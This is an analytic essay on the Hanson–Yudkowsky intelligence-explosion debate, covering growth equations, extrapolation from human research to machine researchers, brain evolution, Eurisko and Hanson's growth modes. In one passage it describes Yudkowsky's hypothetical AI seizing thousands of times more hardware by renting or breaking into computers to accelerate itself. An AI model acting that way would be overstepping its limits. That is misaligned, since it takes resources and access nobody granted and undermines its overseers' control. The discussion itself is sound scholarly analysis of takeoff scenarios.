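Suppose human engineers double the speed of chips every 18 months. In Yudkowsky's 2013 version, the uploaded engineers move to faster chips only when a doubling is complete, so the doublings take 18, 9, 4.5 months and so on, and infinitely many fit into 36 months. If the engineers instead benefit from each small improvement as soon as it is made, the growth rate k is ln 2 / 18 per month and speed is S = 1/(1 − kt). The first doubling takes only 13 months, and speed becomes infinite after 18 / ln 2 months, or about 26.

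Yudkowsky called this scenario "not the tiniest bit realistic" and not very interesting, since it made minds faster but no smarter. He wanted to show that engineers who run on computers are in a different position from engineers who only use them. By 2013 he no longer expected Moore's Law to matter much in an intelligence explosion, because an AI could probably gain more, and sooner, by improving its algorithms and spreading to existing computers than by waiting for new chips.

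### What breaks the result

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) had already explored how far such a model could be weakened. He first assumed that every new piece of knowledge multiplies computer speed, which leads to the same explosion. He thought this assumption "surely too optimistic", since new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. But speed still becomes infinite in finite time if it grows only as the square of knowledge, or as any other power above one. If speed is merely proportional to knowledge, growth is exponential.

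Neither man's equation accounts for the growing number of researchers that Moore's Law required. Jones's equation does, and his β of about 0.2 for chips allows a rough check. If the number of researchers stays fixed but their speed rises in proportion to A, the equation becomes dA/dt = kA^1.8. The exponent would be 2 without diminishing returns, and β would have to reach 1 to stop the acceleration. So if everything in Yudkowsky's scenario runs at the speed of the chips, the diminishing returns in the human record are much too weak to prevent an explosion.

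A temporary halt in chip progress would not prevent an intelligence explosion either. Yudkowsky supposes that chips would have stopped improving between 2020 and 2030 in a world of human engineers. The uploads would also need ten years to get past the obstacle, but in their own subjective time. If they were running 64 times as fast as humans by then, the delay would last about eight calendar weeks.

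Physical work is a more serious problem. Suppose every doubling needs 12 months of thinking at human speed and another 6 months of experiments and construction that faster chips cannot shorten. The doublings then take 18, 12, 9, 7.5 months and so on, approaching 6 months. Progress levels off at about three times its original speed. Yudkowsky's original result depends on his assumption that factories and laboratory equipment speed up with everything else.

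He discussed this difficulty in 2013, noting that sensors and robot arms have improved more slowly than computers and that faster physicists would still have to wait for particle accelerators. But he also observed that most laboratories close at night so that researchers can sleep, which suggests that they are short of thinking time rather than equipment. This is good evidence that somewhat faster researchers would speed up most fields, but it is little help in predicting what researchers who think a thousand times faster would achieve, because they would spend nearly all their time waiting for equipment that had been fast enough for humans.

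In the post on uploads, Yudkowsky guessed that giving Intel's human engineers computers from ten years in the future might cut the doubling time only from 18 months to 17. A former Intel engineer objected in the comments that chip design depended heavily on simulations, and that with such computers a design cycle might run hundreds of times faster. But he added that the number of transistors on a chip depended on the manufacturing process, and that much of the experimentation needed to improve that process would go no faster. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how much the engineers relied on physical simulation.

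This reply affects the equation too, though neither of them mentions it. Human engineers had tools that kept getting faster while the engineers did not. Uploaded engineers would speed up along with their tools, so a simulation that took them a night would still feel like it took a night. They would lose part of what helped produce Moore's Law, and would probably make less progress per year of experience than the historical curve implies. How much less depends on how much the faster tools contributed to the curve, which the engineer did not estimate.

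### One quantity of labour

Hanson called Yudkowsky's model "extremely stark" and said it left out the usual parts of even the simplest growth models. More specifically, he objected to treating speed separately. Simple economic models usually have one quantity of labour, which covers the number of workers, their hours, their training and how fast they think. A model that includes only speed implicitly holds the others constant. Yudkowsky's model does this, since cheaper computing never leads anybody in it to run more researchers, and Yudkowsky admitted the omission.

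Yudkowsky answered that a hundred times as many people do not achieve as much as the same people would in a hundred times as many years. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, so extra people cannot work on them until those earlier results exist. He called this a "thoroughly vetted truth" in software project management. Growth economists allow for something similar with λ, the exponent for duplicated effort. This reason for discounting extra researchers does not apply to one who thinks twice as fast, though that researcher may still have to wait for experiments.

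He also argued that a single quantity of labour would understate the effect of faster chips. With chips a hundred times as fast, a laboratory could run the same researchers a hundred times faster, run a hundred times as many at the old speed, or do some of both. It would choose whichever produced the fastest progress, so it would gain at least as much as it would from speed alone. The argument is sound if the whole laboratory speeds up, but otherwise the gain from speed alone may be small.

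Hanson then accepted that a model could reasonably use a different function for how workers' speed affects labour in the research sector, which left little disagreement about labour. A single aggregate for labour is sensible when studying wages across a whole economy, but it is poorly suited to studying research in which each step depends on the last.

### The same test for both

Counting new assumptions does not show which model is better. Yudkowsky's has fewer terms, but it assumes that the whole economy speeds up with its chips, which leaves a great deal unstated. Hanson states more of his assumptions. He assumes that machines can eventually do any human job, that the economy can build them instantly, and that they never wear out. He also assumes that computer prices keep halving every two years even when the economy is growing ten times as fast as before, which is the kind of fixed timetable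 Yudkowsky thought silly.

Hanson told another reader in the comments that vetting is a matter of degree, and that confidence in a model should depend on how well it has been vetted. By that standard, the two models are closer than he suggested. Economists had tested his production equation only where all the workers were human, and the decades of data that fit Moore's Law all came from engineers who thought at a constant speed. The dramatic result in both models comes entirely from the untested part. Hanson's economy grows by 4.3 percent a year if U stays at zero, and Yudkowsky's chips double in speed every 18 months if the engineers stay at human speed.

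Hanson's warning that it is easy to find models with explosions in them also applies to his own variation with learning by doing. He set that variation aside mainly because its results were so dramatic. This helped him avoid suspicion, and it may suit a reader who wants a cautious lower estimate. But being dramatic does not make a result less likely to be true, and if computers do get cheaper through experience, the conservative version leaves out an important effect.

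Anyone applying the same standard to both models would therefore accept them as ways of working out what follows from their assumptions, and would give little weight to either the 45 percent or the 26 months. Hanson's model is the more complete account of an economy, and he claimed little for it when he announced it, writing in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998) that the analysis "confirms and illuminates simple intuitions". Yudkowsky's equation does the same for an intuition about speed that Hanson's paper does not consider. Hanson could fairly object to using that equation as a forecast, but he had no good reason to exclude it as unvetted while recommending his own model.

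## When findings about humans can be applied to machines

Hanson's production equation and Yudkowsky's version of Moore's Law both take a relationship observed among humans and apply it to machines. Researchers in other fields often make similar inferences. Toxicologists feed a chemical to rats to learn about people, and governments test a welfare programme on one group before offering it to another. The philosopher Daniel Steel's book *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is about such inferences, which he calls extrapolation. In *Comparative process tracing*, a review of the book, Russo (2009) notes that philosophers had largely neglected the subject.

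### The extrapolator's circle

The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a known reason why it should not. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, objects that the less anybody knows about two populations, the fewer differences they can name, and the better justified the extrapolation appears. An economist would make this mistake if he assumed that machines get the same return to research as humans merely because nobody had shown that machines were different.

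A more careful researcher first checks that the two populations are alike in whatever affects the result. But this leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To know that rats respond to a poison as humans do, we seem to need to know how humans respond, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need to study the rats. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) describes the problem in general terms. Suppose X causes Z and Z causes Y in one population, and we want to know whether X causes Y in another. We could check that both steps also happen there, but then we would have answered the question from the second population alone.

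Steel's solution is to compare only some of the steps, a method he calls comparative process tracing. The investigator works out the whole causal chain in the population that is easier to study, identifies the steps where the other population is most likely to differ, and compares the two at those steps. The best step to compare is a late one through which every effect of the cause has to pass. If the cause changes that step in both populations, no earlier difference was large enough to block it, so the investigator need not examine the earlier differences.

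Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould on food crops. It gives rats liver cancer. People exposed to it also get liver cancer more often, but many of them have hepatitis B, which causes the same disease, and nobody could ethically experiment on people to find out whether aflatoxin was also a cause. Eaton, Williams and Coulombe (2025), in *Species Differences in the Biotransformation of Aflatoxin B1*, report that one standard laboratory strain of mouse developed no tumours at doses as high as 150,000 parts per billion. In rainbow trout, 8 parts per billion was enough to cause them. So toxicologists needed to know whether humans respond to aflatoxin more like rats or mice.

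Aflatoxin does little harm until liver enzymes turn it into a highly reactive compound that binds to DNA and causes mutations. Other enzymes can make this compound harmless by attaching it to a small molecule called glutathione before it reaches the DNA. Mouse liver makes the reactive compound nearly twice as fast as rat liver and about five times as fast as human liver, but comparing only this first step would lead to the wrong conclusion, because the important difference is in the second. Mouse liver had about 50 times the detoxifying activity of rat liver in one comparison and 10 times in another. In mice, the amount of aflatoxin bound to DNA was about 1 percent of the amount in rats, and it rose thirtyfold when researchers used up the mice's glutathione, which is good evidence that detoxification is the right step to compare. Human liver had almost no detoxifying activity, so humans resemble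 rats much more than mice at this step.

Rats were a good guide to whether aflatoxin causes cancer in humans, but a poor guide to how much cancer a given dose would cause. In *Comparative metabolism of aflatoxin B1 in mouse, rat and human primary hepatocytes*, Gerdemann, Cramer and colleagues (2023) gave aflatoxin to liver cells from all three species. According to Eaton and colleagues, after four hours at the lower dose, the mouse cells had processed 99 percent of it, the rat cells 78 percent and the human cells only about 20 percent. The human cells had been frozen while the rodent cells were fresh, which may explain part of the gap.

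Steel's formal result has the same limit. As Russo explains, it lets an investigator conclude that a cause raises its effect in the second population, but not by how much. It also requires that no route from cause to effect counteracts another. Research by machines might not meet this condition, because more AI researchers would produce more ideas but would also use chips that could have tested those ideas.

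### When the second population does not exist yet

People had long been eating aflatoxin when toxicologists asked whether it gave them cancer. Khosrowi distinguishes such cases, where the suspected cause and effect have both already occurred, from those economists usually face, where they must predict what a policy will do somewhere it hasn't been tried.

Khosrowi's example is a programme that hands out free bed nets treated with insecticide. The nets reduce malaria in one region, but people in another might use them for fishing. Statistics from a region that has never had nets cannot show which will happen, because the number of nets is zero throughout the data.

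Forecasters in 2008 had the same difficulty with machine researchers, because every researcher in the human record had a brain of roughly the same size, with neurons that worked at roughly the same speed. Economists could not have estimated the effect of a hundredfold change in size or speed from any amount of this data. Khosrowi was not writing about AI, but his argument strengthens Yudkowsky's complaint that growth economists knew only about humans, because the factors Yudkowsky expected to change had hardly varied in the economists' data.

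Khosrowi also suggests testing pieces of the process separately as a partial remedy. Investigators can expose mosquitoes from the new region to the insecticide without handing out nets, and they can ask residents what they would do with a net. Similarly, investigators in 2008 could measure how long it takes to copy a program without having a machine scientist. They could also see that a given computer experiment takes the same number of hours on the same chips whether a human or a machine designed it. But they could not yet test whether a program would come up with experiments worth running, and machines and humans were most likely to differ in this ability.

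### Lucas's critique

Sometimes a change alters the relationships that people were using to predict its results. Steel takes an example from the anthropologist James Scott, which Trott quotes at length. A government irrigation project allowed a Malaysian village to grow two rice crops a year, and at first both landowners and labourers earned more. But the landowners now had to harvest one crop quickly to plant the next, and they found it better to rent combine harvesters than to hire labourers, so wages fell. The project also undermined the feasts and harvest bonuses that landowners had used to secure workers for future seasons. Even an accurate study of the village before the project would therefore have been a poor guide to it afterwards.

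The economist Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that this problem affected nearly all the statistical models that governments used to compare policies. He objected that the models' equations summarised how people behaved under existing policies, and that people would behave differently under new ones. He did not deny that the models forecast well in the short term.

The best-known example is the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many economists had inferred from it that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas built a small model in which the pattern is real but the policy fails.

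In the model, each seller sees the price of his own product but not the general level of prices. If his price goes up, demand for his product may have risen, in which case it pays to produce more. Or all prices may be rising, in which case he gains nothing by it. He cannot tell which, so he guesses from past experience. Averaged over the whole economy, the amount by which output exceeds its normal level is:

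θ × b × (actual price level − expected price level)

Output and prices are in logarithms. The number b measures how much more sellers produce when they believe their own product has become relatively more valuable. The fraction θ (theta) is the share of a surprise price rise that they put down to their own market:

θ = variance of relative prices / (variance of relative prices + variance of the general price level)

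Suppose inflation is usually about 2 percent. A year of 4 percent surprises sellers and they produce more, so an economist who plots many such years finds that higher inflation reliably comes with higher output. The government then aims for 4 percent every year. Sellers come to expect it, the difference between actual and expected inflation returns to zero, and output goes back to normal.

The slope of the trade-off can also change. If the two variances are equal, θ is one half. If a new policy then makes the variance of the general price level four times as large, θ drops to one fifth, and a surprise of the same size has 40 percent of its former effect.

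Lucas expected b to stay the same through such changes, because it depends on how well goods keep in storage and how willing people are to work more now and less later, and monetary policy does not obviously affect either. Economists who know b and understand how sellers form expectations can work out the new slope. In a similar calculation for a tax credit on investment, Lucas finds that firms which expect the credit to come and go would respond about seven times as strongly as firms which expect it to be permanent. So prediction is still possible after a change of regime, but it requires a theory of what produced the old pattern.

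The historical evidence partly supports him. Alogoskoufis and Smith, in *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, studied about a century of data for the United States and somewhat more for Britain, and found large shifts in the equations for wages around 1914, when countries abandoned the gold standard, and again in the late 1960s, as the system of fixed exchange rates broke down. But Blanchard, in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, found that the change in American monetary policy in October 1979 had little direct effect on the Phillips curve, at least until 1982, though it substantially affected the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates. A new regime is therefore a reason to check each relationship for a break, but some may hold for years.

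Lucas asked what happens when the same people face new rules. Replacing human researchers with machines would be a much bigger change than any he considered. Even b might change, since it depends partly on how people feel about working today rather than tomorrow. Which parameters count as deep depends on what is changing, so an economist cannot assume that the parameters that are deep for monetary policy are also deep for AI.

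### How human are the agents in economic models?

Yudkowsky, who had objected to the human-like black boxes in Hanson's models, argues in *Hard Takeoff* that human experience is especially misleading about what happens when a mind gets larger. Humans can't use one bigger human to tackle a big problem, so they add people, who can exchange ideas only through the narrow channel of speech. But nobody would replace one human with four chimpanzees. He admits that the human brain is also better organised than a chimpanzee's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. It does show that the return from adding minds may be a poor guide to the return from enlarging one.

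Hanson answered him the next day in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?* He found the complaint odd, because most critics say economists' models make people too unlike humans. In simple models, people are identical, live forever, know everything, make no mental mistakes and never break a deal. To a first approximation, Hanson wrote, economists "can't usually tell if the agents in their models are AIs or human". He thought the skill lay in knowing which details matter for a given question. For AIs, he suggested the ability to make copies, save backups and run at different speeds. AIs might also trade parts of their minds, or open their minds to inspection to prove they meant to keep a promise. Hanson did not develop the idea of trading mind parts, but an economist could presumably treat a better part as an ordinary product with a cost and a price.

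This is a good answer to the charge that economists build human psychology into their agents, but their models still have human features. In growth models, these are mostly outside the agents. The workforce grows no faster than people have children, and a year of a researcher's time yields about as much thinking as it did a generation ago. An economist can assume perfectly rational, immortal agents and still be describing a human population. Treating mind parts as products also doesn't show how fast they will improve once buyers use them to design the next ones.

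The economist Matt Clancy later raised a similar worry in a debate with the researcher Tamay Besiroglu, published as *The Great Inflection?* (Clancy and Besiroglu 2023). He says that economists try to choose simplifications that would not change the answer in the setting they are studying. The further they take a model from that setting, the more likely it is that one of those simplifications will change the answer.

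### Sorting the assumptions

Examining the assumptions of growth theory one at a time is therefore more useful than asking whether the whole theory applies to machines. Yudkowsky wanted something similar when he proposed asking an economist which parts of each model had been vetted.

| Assumption | When machines do the research | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Resources are scarce | Chips, electricity and laboratories still cost something | Keep |
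| Adding more of one input alone eventually brings smaller gains | Extra researchers still queue for the same equipment | Keep |
| Any number of users can share an idea | Machines can share ideas too | Keep |
| Researchers duplicate some of each other's work (λ) | Copies may coordinate better, or all make the same attempt | Re-estimate |
| Ideas get harder to find (β) | A different kind of searcher may find different ideas hard | Re-estimate |
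| People mostly keep their agreements | Machines may need more policing, or less | Re-estimate |
| A researcher takes twenty years to raise and educate | A trained program can be copied onto any suitable free computer | Drop |
| Each generation has to learn everything again | A copy starts with all the skills of the original | Drop |
| Researchers think at a fixed speed | Speed depends on the hardware and the program | Drop |

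The assumptions marked "keep" are about resources and ideas, so they do not depend on who does the work. But they still allow an explosion if all the inputs grow together, even with diminishing returns to each one. Suppose output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of equipment. Doubling labour alone then raises output by 41 percent, while doubling both raises it by 100 percent. If the extra workers also produce ideas that everyone can use, output eventually more than doubles. Besiroglu relies on this argument. He thinks growth settled down in the twentieth century because human populations cannot grow by more than a few percent a year, whereas computing power grows in proportion to the money invested in it.

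The assumptions marked "re-estimate" are the hardest to judge, because the human figures combine facts about the world with facts about people. Some research is duplicated because two people don't know of each other's work, and machines that shared every result immediately could avoid this. Other research cannot be divided up because one step has to wait for another, and sharing results would not change that. The λ that economists estimate covers both. Likewise, β reflects both how scarce the remaining ideas are and how good humans are at finding them. Jones compares finding ideas to fishing in a pond. The fish become scarcer whoever is fishing, but machines might be better at catching those that remain. Lucas's trade-off presents the same problem, because its slope is the product of θ and b, and economists can estimate only that product from data on a single regime. To separate the two parts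 of λ or β, they would need data from researchers who differ from one another much more than humans do.

The same is true of policing agreements. Yudkowsky argued that an economy of genuinely selfish agents would fall apart or have to spend vastly more on policing itself. In *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, Hanson replied that it might have to spend somewhat more, but not vastly more. Neither gave an estimate, and evidence from human economies could not have supplied one, because humans are not entirely selfish.

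The remaining assumptions fail for machines, though other limits replace them. When researchers can be copied instead of educated, their number no longer depends on births and schools, but on how many chips people can make and power. Jones doubted that better researchers could substitute for more researchers, mainly because each generation has to start learning again, and that reason doesn't apply to copies.

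Growth theory therefore remains usable, provided that economists stop assuming parameter values from human research. In Jones's equation, technology grows at λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce. With machines, the limit on the workforce's growth is gone and the value of λ/β is unknown, but economists can still use the equation to work out what would have to be true for progress to continue at the human pace. If the machine workforce grew ten times as fast as the human one had, and λ/β were half its human value, technology would still advance five times as fast along a path of steady growth. To cancel the gain, λ/β would have to fall by nine tenths. A sceptic about rapid growth would need a reason to expect a fall that large, or to think that the workforce could not grow so quickly. But the equation does not support Yudkowsky's claim that one AI could leave the rest of the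 world behind, because in it all researchers share a single stock of ideas.

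## Evidence from brains and hardware, and evidence from the history of growth

No machines did research in 2008, so Yudkowsky and Hanson both had to infer the return to machine research from other evidence. Yudkowsky looked at how brains had evolved and how computers differ from brains, and Hanson looked at how the world economy had grown over two million years.

In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky borrows the symbol k from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that one neutron goes on to produce. He uses it loosely for the unknown amount of further improvement that each improvement to an AI makes possible. An optimizing compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to run faster, has a low k when run on its own code. Suppose the first round makes it 20 percent faster, and each later gain is a fifth of the one before. The gains are then 20, 4 and 0.8 percentage points and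 so on, and never total more than 25. If k is above one, each round adds more than the last.

Yudkowsky describes three possible outcomes. If k is well below one, self-improvement fizzles out. If k is slightly above one, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole world economy, which is roughly the view he attributes to Hanson. If k is far above one and the rounds of self-improvement are short, the result is an intelligence explosion.

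### Human and chimpanzee brains

A human brain has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's. The two species share about 95 percent of their DNA and separated only a few million years ago, yet only humans have built nuclear reactors. In the posts collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky argues that this enormous gain in ability did not require a brain a thousand times as large or exponentially more time. He assumes that natural selection put roughly constant pressure on brains, so evolution should have slowed down if each improvement had been much harder to find than the one before. But it did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Homo habilis* to *Homo erectus*.

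Hanson replied that a factor of four was far from enough to show that natural selection had not run into diminishing returns. Yudkowsky admitted he could not tell whether a few final changes had completed a nearly finished machine or whether one improvement had led to another in a long series. In 2013 he called his own summary of the evolutionary record "incredibly oversimplified".

Today's gap between humans and chimpanzees also includes everything that people have learned from one another. People with modern brains foraged for tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed, and by Hanson's estimate the foraging economy took over 200,000 years to double. A better brain therefore did not bring fast growth by itself. But it is probably why people could accumulate knowledge at all, since chimpanzees had just as long and accumulated very little.

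Even if we accept the argument, its evidence stops at the human level. Yudkowsky agreed that the design of minds might run into diminishing returns somewhere, and claimed only that evolution had not reached that point when it produced humans. He had a separate reason to expect that minds could be much more intelligent than ours. If a smaller change to a chimpanzee had been enough to start a technological civilisation, a less intelligent species would have started one before us. Humans are therefore probably close to the minimum intelligence that a civilisation needs, and it would be a coincidence if they were also close to the maximum possible. This is a good argument against a limit just above human ability, but it doesn't show how fast intelligence could increase beyond the human level.

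Hanson took a different lesson from the chimpanzees. Early humans pulled away from other apes because useful genes rarely cross between species, so an improvement could spread only if the humans did. Farming and industry spread partly by imitation, and the people who had them first gained a much smaller advantage. Yudkowsky answered, correctly, that humans could not install an AI's improved algorithms in their own heads, but Hanson was asking whether other AIs could copy those algorithms. If they could, humans might fall behind machines without any one machine pulling ahead of the rest.

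### Faster and larger computers

A neuron fires at most about a hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 performed about two billion steps a second, twenty million times as many. Neuroscientists infer from the neuron's firing rate that whatever the brain does in a second takes fewer than about a hundred sequential steps, however many neurons work in parallel. Yudkowsky suspected that much of this parallel activity only makes up for neurons being slow. He thought a well-designed program on a medium-sized computer cluster could think much faster than a person.

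How much faster a program would think than a person depends on how many steps it would have to perform in sequence, so twenty million is not an estimate of the speedup. A program that needed two million steps to do what the brain does in a hundred would think a thousand times as fast as a person, while one that needed two billion would be no faster. Nobody in 2008 had a program whose steps could be counted to settle this. The comparison does show that machines need not be limited by the speed of neurons, as people are.

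An AI could also add hardware quickly. Our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas Yudkowsky imagined an AI spreading to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting computers or breaking into them. He did not assume its ability would rise in proportion. A reader, Michael Vassar, had pointed out that human chess players seem to improve steadily with hours of study, while programs that search through possible moves need exponentially more computing power for the same gains. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI somewhere between the two might improve itself ten times as fast with ten thousand times the computing power.

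That guess implies an elasticity of only one quarter, but a tenfold speedup would still matter a great deal. Yudkowsky thought it could push a slowly improving AI past the critical point, as adding uranium to a pile raises k. But an AI can take over the world's idle computers only once, so spare hardware is a good reason to expect a jump in capability but a much weaker reason to expect rapid growth to continue afterward.

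### Visible flaws and the cost of fixing them

Yudkowsky also pointed to the flaws in human thinking. Scientists chase false leads and cling to bad theories, and he estimated that removing such waste would speed up the thinking part of science at least a thousandfold. Hanson granted that evolution had probably missed substantial improvements to the design of minds, but he did not think the visible flaws showed how easy it would be to find many such improvements quickly.

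In 2010 Hanson compared a mind to New York City. Land there is worth trillions of dollars because of how the city is organised, and nobody fully understands that organisation. Many people can name flaws in the city, but no planner expects to discover a theory that would make a new city vastly better all at once, because a city works well when thousands of details fit together. Hanson thought minds were similar, while Yudkowsky thought intelligence came mostly from a few deep design principles. Neither could demonstrate his view without a working AI.

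Thorstad, a philosopher, later made the most systematic case against rapid returns in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. He argues against the claim that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He calls this claim extraordinary, says it needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four reasons to expect growth to slow.

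One argument against an intelligence explosion is that ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, it produced less than one. Thorstad argues that machines would meet the same difficulty, because easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking. He is right about that, but progress can continue if research effort grows fast enough, as it did with computer chips, and machines that multiply would add to that effort. To rule out an explosion, Thorstad would need to show that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than machines' ability to find them.

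Thorstad's argument about bottlenecks is stronger. If engineers can speed up nine tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Somebody has to mine materials, build factories and generate electricity before better hardware exists, and he doubts that all these steps could become thousands of times more efficient overnight. The argument does not depend on how clever the researchers are. But it applies mainly to hardware, and Yudkowsky expected an AI to start with its own software, where a change takes effect as soon as the new code runs.

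Thorstad also cites physical limits. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips can take only so much power before they overheat. Yudkowsky accepted that physics sets limits but expected them to be very high compared with a human brain, so the existence of limits alone can't show which of them is right.

Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He reports that Neil Thompson and colleagues studied chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, and found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains. This is a serious objection to treating processor speed as a measure of intelligence. But whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. In chess, each 400-point rise in rating multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise is linear in points and exponential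 in odds. Neither scale measures how much better the program has become at designing its successor.

Thorstad's reply to Chalmers is more convincing. Chalmers defended the idea that smarter designers build proportionally smarter machines by observing that Alan Turing was only somewhat more capable than an average person but designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing and still unable to design a computer. The same objection limits the chimpanzee argument, which is also based on one stretch of a curve and cannot show that the rest has the same slope.

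### Tools that improve tools

Hanson began the 2008 debate with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use a set of tools to improve those same tools, keep nearly all the improvements to itself, and emerge only when it can dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of success.

Hanson thought the engineer Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including improving computers. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents like those later used on the web. Engelbart never suggested that his team would take over the world, and it did not come close. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key insights are rarely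 enough, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools had never helped with the difficult part of the work. A word processor saves typing, but the writer still has to think of good sentences. If Engelbart overestimated tenfold the share of writing effort spent struggling with the typewriter, an expected gain of 20 percent would shrink to 2 percent. His team also depended on progress made elsewhere. If a group produces only 1 percent of the advances it uses, becoming 50 percent more productive speeds up its progress by half a percent. An AI able to do most of the intellectual work of improving AI would not have this problem.

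This is a good explanation of why Engelbart failed, and it replaces a vague appeal to recursion with a measurable condition, the share of the work that AI does. Accepting it also means conceding a good deal to Hanson, because as long as that share is small, a project gains little by keeping its improvements secret, and his picture of broad, shared progress should hold. Engelbart's case is not evidence about what happens when the share is large.

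Another test involved software that modified itself. In the early 1980s the AI researcher Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that solved problems with rules of thumb and had further rules for improving its rules, including the ones that did the improving. For example, it started with the rule "investigate extreme cases" and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Eurisko won a championship in a war game called Traveller without having played a human before. But its improvements to itself led to fewer and fewer new ones, even with Lenat helping it discard bad rules, and eventually it stopped making progress.

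Yudkowsky thought Eurisko had stalled because it changed its rules more or less blindly, without understanding what made a rule good. Lenat thought it lacked common-sense knowledge, and he went on to build Cyc, an enormous store of such knowledge entered by hand. Hanson found Lenat's explanation quite plausible. We can't tell from one failure which explanation is right, but we can tell that a program able to rewrite itself won't necessarily have a k above one, as Yudkowsky himself said.

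Yudkowsky concluded that a self-improving AI would either stall, as Eurisko had, or explode. He thought it would grow at a pace comfortable for humans only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate. Hanson was replying to this claim when he warned about implausible business plans. Yudkowsky then said that companies suffer from bad incentives, regulation and taxes, none of which would hold back a single mind. Hanson answered that people take the easiest opportunities first, which causes diminishing returns almost everywhere.

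Yudkowsky's "keyhole", the range of conditions that lead to moderate growth, is wider than he suggested. If r, the exponent in the basic growth equation, is somewhat below one, an AI's capability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Human researchers and new chips would also keep improving it. Yudkowsky could still argue that these moderate outcomes are unlikely, but he would need evidence about r.

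### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's main evidence comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so the estimates are based on population and on the assumption that most people lived close to subsistence. He found that a few successive periods of exponential growth, which he calls modes, described the estimates well, each much faster than the one before.

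He fitted two versions. The simpler one adds the modes together. The one he prefers also lets neighbouring modes help or displace each other, so a transition can be gradual or sudden.

| Mode | Doubling time, preferred version | Doubling time, simple sum |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the largest animal brains | 34 million years | 34 million years |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 230,000 years |
| Farming | 909 years | 860 years |
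| Unnamed mode, from 1730 | none | 58 years |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 15 years |
| Next mode, if the pattern continues | 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks | 0.05, 0.1, 1 or 4 years |

In the preferred version, each new mode grew between about 140 and 250 times as fast as the one before. Hanson gets the forecast in the last row by dividing the industrial doubling time of 6.3 years by each of these ratios in turn, which gives a new doubling time of about two weeks. He thought such a transition likely within the next century.

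Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent, was therefore also forecasting an enormous change. The world economy was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, so his preferred version implies growth roughly 340 to 600 times as fast. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow more than six-million-fold in a year. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one AI could rise from insignificance in about a week, what would cause the growth, and whether a single project could leave everyone else behind. Hanson expected the whole world to speed up together, as it more or less had with farming and industry.

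The two versions fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.7 and 1.8 percent, but one gives a next doubling time of about two weeks and the other allows four years. The difference comes mostly from whether the Industrial Revolution counts as one slow transition or two quick ones. Hanson's published estimates varied for a similar reason. Hanson (1998) gave a range of one month to four years in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short online message from June of that year. In the debate he said a week to a month.

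Hanson tested both versions by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and projecting economic growth over the next century. The simple sum predicted growth by a factor of 35, close to the actual 37. His preferred version predicted only 22, mainly because it put the full arrival of industry forty years too late. Its estimate of industry's doubling time was 6.4 years, close to the 6.3 years estimated from the full data, and Hanson concluded that the method was better at estimating rates than dates. But this tested whether the curves could follow a transition that had already begun. The same method could not have predicted farming from foraging, because there was no earlier economic transition to extrapolate from.

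### What counts as a similar case

Hanson lists three jumps in growth, to foraging, farming and industry, but only the last two are from one kind of economy to another. The first compares the growth of an economy with the growth of animal brains, which he admits are not directly comparable. His account of the foraging period before 10,000 BC also depends on just two population estimates. When Yudkowsky asked how surprised he would be if the series failed to continue, Hanson put the chance of that at between a quarter and a half.

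Yudkowsky wanted to know why the jumps had happened, why they had been of similar size, and whether the same causes were still at work. Without answers, he saw no reason to expect the next jump to match the last ones. He imagined two inventions, a self-improving AI and a series of drugs that each raised people's IQ by five points. Hanson's method gives the same doubling time, a month, for both. Yudkowsky thought that was far too slow for the AI and far too fast for the drugs. He thought the drugs might bring the doubling time down to seven years.

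Hanson replied that his estimate was an average over whatever the next great innovation turned out to be, and that he was not claiming every innovation would have the same effect. This is a fair defence of the method, but it also limits the method's use in this dispute. A forecast that averages over all possible causes is useful to someone who does not know which one is coming, but when the question is specifically about AI that improves AI, whatever is known about that cause has to take precedence over the average.

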